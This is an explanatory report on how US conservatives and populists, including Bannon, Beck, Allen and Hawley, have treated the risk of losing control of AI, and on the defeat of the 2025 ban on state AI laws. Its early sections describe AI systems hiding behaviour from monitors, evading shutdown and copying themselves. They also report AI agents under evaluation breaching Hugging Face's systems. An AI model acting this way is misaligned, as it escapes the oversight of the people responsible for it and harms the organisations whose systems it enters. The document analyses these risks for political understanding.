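# Conservative and Populist Concern About Loss of Control of AI in US Politics

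## What loss of control means and where the parties stood before 2025

Conservative and populist concern about loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) became visible in United States politics in 2025, when commentators and activists on the right, joined by some Republican legislators, began to warn that advanced AI could escape human control. They helped to defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and some signed calls to prohibit the most powerful systems. But in September 2026 the Republican president, Donald Trump, called AI risk a hoax. Many of those who gave these warnings also had other complaints about AI, involving jobs, children, censorship or the power of technology companies. This section defines loss of control to distinguish it from those complaints, and describes the parties' positions before 2025 so that readers can judge whether they have moved.

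### Loss of control and superintelligence

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The two are often discussed together because a system more intelligent than its overseers would be hard to stop, but a superintelligent system might stay obedient, and a less capable one might escape human control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some researchers tie loss of control to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

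Official definitions of loss of control overlap but differ in breadth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, limits the term to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose wording appears in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if the loss is temporary. The broadest definition, in a US bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators", which, read literally, covers even easily fixed faults.

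Stix and colleagues deal with this spread by grading events by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the standard example. A senator who calls AI "out of control" could mean any of the three, or just that the industry is growing too fast.

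The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three conditions for loss of control. A system must be able to hide its behaviour from monitors, carry out long plans and get round attempts to shut it down. It must also have a tendency to use these capabilities, which usually means misalignment, a conflict between the system's goals and the intentions of its developers or users. Finally, it must operate in a setting that gives it access to important computers or institutions. Misalignment can arise from training that seems harmless. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and headed for the old location.

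The evidence changed during 2026. In February the report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, reported on the incident in September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together in a real system outside the laboratory. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that halting this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents. By late 2026, politicians concerned about loss of control could therefore cite an actual event, where in early 2025 they had been discussing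 a forecast.

### Concerns that resemble it

Complaints about AI are best sorted by whether a person could still stop the system. In cases of misuse, someone can, because a criminal who has an AI model write malicious code is still directing it. In cases of job loss, an employer who replaces clerks with software has chosen to do so and could choose otherwise. AI surveillance generally works as the police force or company that bought it intends. People who complain about corporate power assume that someone controls AI, and they object to who does.

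Child safety concerns come closer to loss of control, because a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice is behaving in a way its maker probably did not intend. But the company can withdraw or retrain the chatbot, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats misleading advice as a reliability problem, separate from loss of control.

Some cases are hard to classify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts "passively ceding control" as loss of control. This happens when people hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back, and it does not require a machine to rebel. The international report sets this passive form aside and discusses similar cases partly under threats to human autonomy. The difference makes some populist speeches hard to interpret. A speaker who warns that machines will run the economy and leave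 people without a purpose may be describing passive loss of control or, in grand terms, unemployment. Misuse can also turn into loss of control if somebody deliberately instructs a system to escape its overseers.

Conservatives sometimes distinguish loss of control from other AI risks. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, an essay for *The American Conservative*, Nicastro (2026) summarised a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. His summary listed economic disruption, cyber and biological attacks and then, "most ominously of all", the complete loss of control of AI systems. People arguing about politics usually separate these concerns less clearly. When the reporter David Weigel (2025) described the worries of Trump's supporters in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he mentioned jobs, male loneliness, the decline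 of reading and the rights of states. A person can have all four worries without believing that people will lose control of AI. So a statement is good evidence of concern about loss of control only where the speaker describes systems that people cannot correct or stop.

### The parties before 2025

Loss of control of AI became an issue in national politics in 2023 and was not associated with either party. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed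 to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most powerful models. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Hawley was the senior Republican.

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), dated 30 October, then gave the concern a small place in federal policy. It defined a class of large models whose abilities could seriously threaten security or public health, and gave three examples of such abilities. Two concerned misuse: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating powerful cyberattacks. The third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Defense One (2024) reported that developers of these models had to share safety-test results with the government under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct private industry.

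Most of the order dealt with matters other than loss of control. Its eight principles included civil rights and equity, collective bargaining for workers, consumer protection and privacy. A Republican could dislike it for any of these without having a view on loss of control, and Republican leaders' objections were of this kind. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) made repeal official in its platform of 8 July 2024. In the chapter on the economy, between the sections on cryptocurrency and space, the party called the order "dangerous" and said it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". In its place, it offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Adam Thierer, quoted in the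 R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, saw a backlash against Biden's attempt to make AI law by decree.

The platform is thus poor evidence that Republicans had considered loss of control and dismissed it. It shows that the party's leaders thought of AI regulation as a matter of free speech and economic growth. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as Fortune (2025) reported. The break from Biden's policy was less complete than it looked at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI includes tasks similar to those in Biden's order.

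Democrats were also divided. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed a bill from Democratic legislators that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Musk, by then campaigning for Trump, had supported the bill.

Local officials from the two parties were closer in their views than the platform suggests. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials of counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and again in 2023, with about 500 responses each time. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials from both parties also held similar views on most of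 AI's risks and benefits, but differed more over what government should do. The question was about regulation in general, so an official who wanted privacy rules and one who feared losing control of AI would have given the same answer.

### Vance in Paris, and two parts of one coalition

Vice President JD Vance (2025) gave the clearest statement of the new administration's position on 11 February 2025, in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He told the summit, the third in a series of international meetings on AI, that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and its growth must favour workers. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said. Deseret News (2025) reported that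 he also declined to sign the summit's final statement.

Vance did not deny that AI could be dangerous. He compared it to a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse better than loss of control, because a sword cannot act on its own. He then closed by saying that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window, but focus matters".

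Vance was also suspicious of the people asking for safety rules. He argued that when a "massive incumbent" requests regulation, officials should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the incumbent. This was a fair question after Altman's proposal for licences, and a populist one. Vance used it to argue for deregulation, though distrust of large AI companies could just as easily lead someone to want stricter rules for them.

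That ambiguity exists throughout Trump's coalition. The tech right consists of the investors, executives and officials who favour fast AI development and light regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, was its most prominent member in government. The populist right distrusts elites and large corporations, including technology companies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, is one of its best-known figures. Vance had links to both groups. Fortune (2024) noted during the campaign that his ties to Silicon Valley opponents of regulation had influenced his views on AI.

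In March 2025 Vance responded to a journalist who had written that the Paris speech exposed a conflict between the coalition's "techno-optimists" and its "populist right". In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (Vance, 2025), a speech to technology founders and investors, he called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and said the conflict was overstated. The populist fears he described were about people being cut off from their jobs, communities and sense of purpose, under leaders who think welfare can replace employment. He recalled asking a technology executive at a dinner what would give purpose to people who lost their jobs, and being told "digital, fully immersive gaming". He did not mention loss of control. By November, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies was telling Weigel that Sacks represented an industry whose interests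 were "fundamentally misaligned with the base".

### Three meanings of realignment

Realignment is a lasting change in which parties, or groups within them, take each side of an issue. On AI risk, it could mean three things. The parties could swap sides, with Republicans coming to favor restraint and Democrats speed. The issue could become cross-cutting, dividing each party more than it divides the parties from each other. Or one party could come to "own" the issue, as the political scientist John Petrocik used the term in 1996, meaning that voters believe it would handle the problem better, whatever the other party proposes.

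*Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, is the classic account of the parties swapping positions on an issue, in this case race. Until the early 1960s Republicans in Congress had, on average, the more liberal record on civil rights, because so many Democrats came from the segregationist South. Within a few years the positions reversed. Members of Congress and presidential candidates moved first, party activists responded, and ordinary voters were slower to change how they saw the parties. Carmines and Stimson thought that such transformations were rare and that most new issues fade or become part of existing disputes.

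If leaders move first, a change in public opinion may simply reflect their influence. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people form opinions largely from the messages of political elites, which they accept or resist according to their existing loyalties. In his account, attentive citizens of both parties move together when elites agree and split when elites divide by party. Gabriel Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), used repeated surveys of the same people and found that voters more often adopt the positions of a politician they already like than choose a politician for those positions. Hatz and colleagues raise the same possibility for AI if regulation becomes polarised. The populist right complicates this prediction, because Republican voters have been hearing opposing messages from elites they trust.

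Each meaning of realignment would leave different traces.

| | Leaders' words | Legislators' acts | Voters' opinions | Election results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parties swap sides | Republican leaders warn of loss of control; Democratic leaders play it down | Most Republicans vote for limits and most Democrats against | Republicans become the more worried party and remain so | Republicans win on restraint against Democrats who defend the industry |
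| The issue cuts across both parties | Leaders quarrel within each party | Bills have sponsors from both parties, and votes split both | Differences within each party exceed the gap between them | Fights over AI break out in both parties' primaries |
| One party owns the issue | One party's leaders raise it constantly; the other's avoid it | One party writes most of the serious bills | Voters across party lines trust the same party to handle it | That party's candidates gain votes by raising it in general elections |

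Biden's order had made AI's evasion of human control a concern of federal policy, and Trump had revoked it. For the parties to swap positions, Republicans would have to take up the concern and Democrats would have to drop it. If Republicans took it up while Democrats kept it, the result would be agreement between the parties or a split among Republicans. The change would also have to last, since a burst of speeches or a single vote can reflect a passing alliance.

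The four kinds of evidence also do not deserve equal weight. Statements carry little political risk, but only they show which danger a speaker has in mind. Votes carry more risk, particularly votes against a president of the same party, but a legislator may vote to protect state AI laws out of concern for federalism or child safety. Polls have the weakness that Lenz identified. Election results are even harder to interpret. Weigel reported that Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI in the November 2025 off-year elections, but several of them had been asking companies to pay more for the electricity their data centres use.

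## What populist-right figures say about AI escaping human control

Populist conservatives who attack AI make three separate claims, often in the same speech. The first is that AI systems will act on their own and escape human control. The second is that AI will give technology companies or the government too much power over everyone else. The third is an objection to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Those who raise it fear that AI will change human nature or leave ordinary people with no place in the world.

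These claims call for different remedies. Breaking up the largest AI companies would address the complaint about power but would do little about a system that nobody can switch off. Joe Allen, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck have said that AI itself could escape control, and Allen explains how in the most detail. Tucker Carlson and Senator Josh Hawley have talked mostly about power, work and human nature.

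### Systems that act on their own

Allen is a writer and former concert rigger who served as "transhumanism editor" of *War Room*, Bannon's podcast. In *Dark Aeon* (2023), he defined transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and counted the billions of people who use smartphones as its present stage. Besides this claim about human nature, the book contains an argument about loss of control, in a passage that Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) reprints.

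Allen compares advanced AI to a calculator, which can beat any human at arithmetic. He argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would likewise beat humans at nearly any task its developers trained it for, including persuasion, deception, replication and acquiring resources. He predicts that these systems will operate across the internet with more autonomy as they become more complex and less predictable. If people let them rewrite their own code, he says, they could copy themselves and mutate "like bacteria in an irradiated Petri dish", and countless copies would instantly learn whatever one of them learned.

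Allen's list overlaps with the capabilities that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as conditions for loss of control. But he does not explain how a system with these capabilities would become misaligned. The comparison with bacteria is a partial answer, since things that copy themselves and mutate can spread without anyone intending it.

By September 2026, Allen could point to a real event. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes his debate before a hard-right audience with Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir. Allen called the data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" and said that they had "already broken out and invaded other companies", probably referring to the AI agents that had breached Hugging Face that summer. The immigration metaphor suited the audience, but Allen was also making a factual claim that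 AI systems had gone where they should not.

In the same debate Allen complained that technology was deranging children, that technology companies were taking over schools and that relationships were becoming synthetic. He blamed billionaires who made decisions for people like him without consulting them. He said the only solution was intervention by "big daddy gummint", though the movement distrusts Washington.

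Bannon talks more about the size of the change than about how AI would escape. On his podcast in June 2025, according to Salon (2025), he called it the most radical transformation in human history. He described the leading developers, among them Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, as the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", and said the most irresponsible people were in charge of it. In a December interview with the technologist Jon Stokes for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, he said "you can't unwind this" once down the path. As evidence, he quoted a technology leader who predicted that AI would make all the decisions within ten years and then hoped it would be "good AI".

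Irreversibility is part of what loss of control means, so Bannon belongs with Allen here. But his prediction could come true either because machines seize the decisions or because people passively give them up, and he does not say which he expects. His best-known line on the subject, "We are summoning the demon", which comes from a 2014 interview with Musk, does not make this clear either.

Much of what Bannon says assumes that somebody will be in charge. He told Stokes that the fundamental question was "Who controls the country?", and offered the "tech bros" and the American people as the two possible answers. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025) shows that when he said "These people are out of control" on *War Room* in November 2025, he was describing AI developers. A search of his broadcasts for "out of control" would therefore overstate how worried he was about machines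 that day.

Steve Bannon's proposed remedies are better evidence that he worries about AI escaping human control. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. In May 2026 he joined more than 60 Trump allies in asking the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He would have little reason to ask for tests of how a model behaves if he cared only about who owns AI. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that he was due to appear in September with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a Washington assembly whose organisers had adopted the principle that humans must remain in charge of AI.

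Beck, a radio host and the founder of the conservative outlet The Blaze, has been warning of an AI takeover for years. In The Blaze's *Elon Musk’s AI 'singularity' WARNING explained*, he draws on Musk to describe AI reaching human-level general intelligence and then superintelligence, after which society changes quickly and unpredictably. When Musk's company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Beck told listeners that this was the last year "before things get really weird". The remark entered the record of a House hearing through The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025).

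Beck made his plainest statement later in 2025, in an interview with Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. "This is the end of humanity if we lose control of our technology", Beck said, according to The Blaze, and he urged his audience to sign the institute's petition. He blamed Altman, who in his view "believes he's creating God". But Tegmark did most of the reasoning in the interview. He called the competition with China a "suicide race" and argued that governments could regulate AI as they had regulated medicines after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Tegmark could not easily have reached Beck's conservative audience alone.

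In December 2025, Beck also proposed a constitutional amendment to deny AI legal personhood forever. The Blaze's *18 months to dystopia* (2025) presented it as a way to act before AI demanded rights. A system with legal rights could presumably ask a court to stop its owner from switching it off, so the amendment would remove one way that humans could lose control of AI. It would not stop a system from copying itself onto other computers, because doing so requires no legal rights.

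Luke Nicastro argued in *The American Conservative* in September 2026 that the need for a political response to the risk of AI escaping human control was becoming urgent. He relied on testimony from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic because he believed the company was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on keeping AI aligned with human aims, said that Coxon was right and put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10 percent. Nicastro also cited Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down and the support of nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies. His argument depends on the judgement of these insiders, but unlike much other populist writing on AI, it does not bring in demons or data centres.

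### Companies and governments that gain too much power

In May 2026 Carlson spoke of "a slave state run by machines", a phrase that can make him sound like Allen when quoted alone. Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* (2026) quotes it in context. Carlson was summarising what AI developers had been telling the public, that their products would end human autonomy, jobs and the economy. He complained that nobody had made a real effort to explain how AI would be good for ordinary people.

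Carlson's own accusation concerned surveillance. He argued that AI needs data centres and that data centres help the government spy on Americans, and he blamed Trump for encouraging both. The subjects of his two-hour debate with the investor Kevin O'Leary about a huge data centre planned for Utah were electricity, lost jobs and, again, surveillance, according to the summary of The Tucker Carlson Show's *DEBATE* (2026). Fear of government surveillance is close to the opposite of fear of losing control of AI, although a person can hold both.

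Other broadcasters say similar things. Matt Walsh of the Daily Wire warned of "Big Tech oligarchs" with new surveillance tools and of millions of jobs disappearing at once. Alex Jones said "globalists" were deploying AI to replace ordinary people. Terry Schilling, president of the socially conservative American Principles Project, told Bannon's audience that AI wanted to "subjugate us and colonize all of rural America". He then listed the harms as higher energy and water costs and lower land values.

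Unlike most of the dozen or so right-wing critics whom Media Matters quoted from the spring of 2026, Megyn Kelly complained that people were not discussing the "existential threat" AI could pose to human life, though she too moved on to children's livelihoods. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, was collecting remarks for an article partly about data centres, so its selection probably overstates how much these hosts talk about land and power bills. Even so, AI escaping human control was a minor subject in that spring's broadcasts.

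### Technology that changes human nature

Hawley gave the most complete version of the case against transhumanism on 4 September 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He opened with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He said Silicon Valley's technology leaders were on the same quest. He argued that money could not explain their fervour for AI and that they wanted to reinvent human existence.

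Hawley then argued that transhumanism is a project for the few. He quoted the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley said that people who live by physical labour, such as farmers and construction workers, have no place in that future. He argued that every major digital product of the past twenty years had transferred power "from us to them", and that AI would entrench the people who already had the most. He said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work, and cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. He believed this would eventually lead to a caste system in which genetically modified people ruled over everyone else.

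Hawley wanted to reserve most jobs, including all driving, for humans, and to make companies report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. He proposed property rights in personal data and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. He also said the government should inspect all frontier AI systems, the one item on his list that would help against loss of control. But he said the purpose was to learn what "the tech titans plan to build and deploy", and that protecting children should be the "lodestar". *ICYMI* (2025), his office's extracts from the speech, includes the passages on the common man, jobs and children but omits the one on inspections.

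In the speech, Hawley presented AI as carrying out its makers' bad intentions, and never argued that it would disobey them. His emphasis changed little in his speeches over the next year. In 2026 he told a gala of the populist think tank American Compass (2026) that the country's founding covenant should guide its policy on AI.

Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute spoke at the same 2025 conference and called transhumanism "an existential threat to human dignity". Kelly also used the word "existential", but Bovard was not predicting human extinction. She objects to AI that replaces human knowledge, relationships or craft. She told Stokes that she was not "a complete doomer on AI" and welcomed it as a tool, for instance in health care and transport.

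*The American Conservative*, which later published Nicastro, carried a reply to both speakers that month. *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia* called transhumanism a fringe idea and said that Hawley needed a frightening enemy to sell policies that would please labour unions. It argued that Trump's voters had rallied against immigration and "wokeness", and that automation would serve them by reducing the demand for migrant workers. It still accepted "some basic regulations to prevent something like Skynet from taking over the world", a reference to the rogue military AI of the *Terminator* films. Hawley's speech on transhumanism, by contrast, did not mention loss of control.

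| Speaker | AI escapes control | Companies or government gain too much power | Technology changes human nature | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | Yes, through systems that copy and improve themselves | Yes | Yes | Government intervention |
| Bannon | Yes, as a change nobody can reverse | Yes | Yes | Tests before release; a ban on superintelligence |
| Beck | Yes, once AI exceeds human intelligence | Partly, in attacks on Altman | Yes | A ban on superintelligence; no legal personhood for AI |
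| Nicastro | Yes, on the word of industry insiders | Not a main theme | Not a main theme | Political limits on AI development |
| Carlson | Only when summarising developers | Yes, mainly through surveillance | Not a main theme | A public account of who benefits |
| Hawley (2025 speech) | No | Yes | Yes | Rules on jobs, data and children; inspections |
| Bovard | No | Yes, in the values developers impose | Yes | AI as a tool, never a substitute for people |

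### Religious conservatives

Evangelical leaders spoke clearly about loss of control before most of the broadcasters did. On 21 May 2025 the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to Trump, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration and Moore had served on the evangelical board of his first campaign, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The other signatories included the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

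The signatories asked for powerful AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They cited warnings from hundreds of AI researchers and from "our friend Elon Musk". They blamed no one. They addressed Trump as "the AI President", placed by Providence to guide the technology, and requested only an advisory council that would include ethicists and people of faith. They did not want to slow down, and wrote of the AI race, "We must win". Their position is consistent if developers can keep improving tools without building autonomous machines, but they did not say who would set or enforce that limit.

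The Future of Life Institute hosts the letter on its website and has campaigned against uncontrolled AI since well before 2025. The institute may have influenced the letter's wording about control, though the signatories endorsed it and added their own theological concerns. They wrote, for instance, that nearly all religious traditions warn against a world without work.

Many religious objections to AI on the populist right would apply even if humans kept control of it. The evangelical magazine WORLD praised Hawley for challenging the "transhumanist quest" of Silicon Valley, and Bannon told Stokes that the Holy Spirit makes people the image of God and that developers were now putting man in God's role. On that view, building the machine would be blasphemy even if it were perfectly obedient. Bovard worries that chatbots could serve as "portals" for evil, a concern that no shutdown switch or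 safety test would settle. She draws on a belief, found in Catholic and Orthodox tradition, that the boundary between this world and the spiritual one is thin in places, and she thinks Silicon Valley's materialists cannot see the danger.

Stokes, a Christian, thinks Bannon's demon and the superintelligence feared by atheist researchers are the same threat under different names. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI able to improve itself would soon surpass humanity and wipe it out, probably as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Stokes does not believe in superintelligence and compares such talk to boys telling ghost stories round a campfire. Treating the two as the same threat is generous to Bannon, who offers no chain of reasoning like Yudkowsky and Soares's.

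In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. The evangelical signatories had cited him a year earlier for taking the name of Leo XIII, who was pope during the Industrial Revolution. Bannon, who is Catholic, had made his religious case by the end of 2025, so the encyclical cannot have been its source. Stokes suspected that talk of summoning demons would make the pope uncomfortable. A Catholic conservative may welcome the encyclical's defence of human dignity, and accept its claim about human nature, without expecting machines to escape control.

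### Exaggeration, China and the populists' answers

The tech right has replied that the fears are overblown. Curtis Yarvin, a writer popular with parts of the new right, said at the Dallas event that Silicon Valley's engineers were "high on their own supply". Lonsdale placed AI in an American tradition that ran from the railroads to the Boeing 747, and compared the complaints to "Black Lives Matter hysteria". The pro-technology newsletter Faster, Please! mocked Hawley for treating AI as a plot by elites against working people. The comparison with railroads works well against predictions of permanent unemployment, but it does not address Allen's point about systems that copy themselves, which railroads cannot do.

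Some commentators accuse China of stirring up opposition to AI. Lonsdale spoke of "psyops from China", and Allen replied that the claim rested partly on a report about 200 accounts that few people had seen. O'Leary said on Fox Business that China was fuelling protests against data centres. Fox later apologised on air and said there was "no evidence" for this.

The more serious argument is that China will keep going if America slows down. Hawley's critic in The American Conservative wrote that China would develop AI without such limits and pull ahead, leaving Americans with its harms and none of its benefits. Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former deputy director of the FBI, warned that China would use advanced AI to hack American banks and water plants. Nicastro thought "beat China" had become the White House's main justification for rapid development.

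Populists have answered the argument that the US must beat China in the AI race in different ways, depending on what they fear. Walsh asked what good it would do to win the race if the prize was mass poverty and surveillance. Michael Toscano made a similar point at the 2025 conference, saying that families would have to give up a happier future for the sake of victory. Both men conceded that China might win. Tegmark, whose answer Beck broadcast, did not. He argued that superintelligence would take power away from both governments, and that China's leaders have their own reasons not to build it because they value control above technological dominance. His argument fails if Chinese leaders believe they can control superintelligence.

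Beck has not stayed with Tegmark's view. In June 2026 he told opponents of data centres that they were wrong, and asked how they would feel about their grandchildren "under the thumb of an all-powerful AI that comes from China". He could reconcile the two positions by supporting data centres for ordinary AI while opposing superintelligence, but he did not draw that distinction.

Some of the sharpest doubts come from populists with no connection to the technology industry. In September 2026 the blogger Sundance (2026), in *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized*, accused Musk, Amodei and Barack Obama of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sundance also predicted an AI-driven attack shortly before the midterms, launched deliberately by people. Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asked whether warnings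 of extinction were an excuse for global control. Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, dismissed talk of doom but accepted the dangers of cyberattacks, economic damage and control of information.

The same executives build AI and warn about it, so a populist who distrusts them could reasonably believe the warnings or dismiss them. Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, though, because he gave up a lucrative job to issue it. An executive who wants rules that hurt competitors may still be right that the systems are dangerous.

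### What public words can show about belief

A broadcast shows that a speaker thought an argument worth making to a particular audience, but the speaker may not believe it. Hosts need listeners, and Stokes observed that the image of a malevolent machine god is a powerful way to rally people against AI. He also thought that populists raise water, electricity and jobs mainly to weaken the billionaires. He noted that Bannon will tell any reporter that AI is draining the aquifers, although data centres use a small share of the country's fresh water. If Bannon picks arguments for their usefulness, his remarks on loss of control are also weaker evidence of what he believes.

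Allen and Beck's records suggest that their concern about AI is sincere rather than opportunistic. Allen published his account of self-copying AI in 2023, before Trump's coalition had begun to fight over the subject and long before the Hugging Face breach made it topical. Beck defended data centres, which put him at odds with a popular cause on his own side. He would have had no reason to do that if he were only following his audience's dislike of the industry.

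When a politician doesn't mention loss of control, it is harder to tell what he thinks about it. Hawley left it out of his 2025 speech to national conservatives, but the bill he sponsored with Richard Blumenthal defines it broadly. He evidently knew of the danger and took it seriously enough to propose legislation. He may have judged that his audience would care more about truckers and children.

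## How the ban on state AI laws was defeated, and what arguments defeated it

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Less than six weeks later, after protests from Republican governors, activists and broadcasters, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Steve Bannon, interviewed for Nguyen's Verge article *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, called the result "our Lexington and Concord against AI", a reference to the first battles of the American Revolution. The people who defeated the ban talked mainly about children, musicians and the powers of the states. Few of them mentioned AI escaping human control, and the ban would very probably have failed even if none had.

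### From the House to the Senate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed the moratorium in 2024 to give Congress time to write one national set of rules, and to spare companies from complying with dozens of state laws in the meantime. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025. Sam Altman told him there that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of regulation (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

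House Republicans put the ban into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending measures. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. According to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, the ban covered both existing and new laws, including those on facial recognition and on software used in hiring and housing. It made an exception for laws with criminal penalties, but a civil law requiring developers to keep advanced AI under human control would have been unenforceable. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

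Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, was one of the 215 members who voted for the bill, which would have failed by one vote if she had voted no. On 3 June she admitted that she had not known about the ban, which was on pages 278 and 279. She called it "a violation of state rights" and threatened to oppose the bill if it came back from the Senate with the ban still in it. Democrats mocked her for not reading the bill before voting for it.

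Greene's post, which the Washington Examiner published, also said of AI that even experts had "no idea what it may be capable of". The next day, in an interview for Caldwell's *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), she said that AI's own creators "don't know if AI will kill us all". This is the clearest reference to catastrophe that any Republican in Congress made during the fight, but she returned at once to federalism, asking whether she was supposed to "destroy federalism" because of a promise that Congress would regulate AI later.

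House Speaker Mike Johnson told Caldwell he liked the ban "in its current form". He said some of the reasons for it were classified, and that Democratic states might overregulate AI and leave the country exposed to China. He also argued the ban respected states' rights, because states could still pass criminal laws and laws that apply to everyone.

Cruz then had to rewrite the ban to comply with Senate rules. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions from such bills if they are mainly about something other than the budget. Cruz's new version therefore required states not to regulate AI for ten years if they wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who rules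 on such questions, accepted this version.

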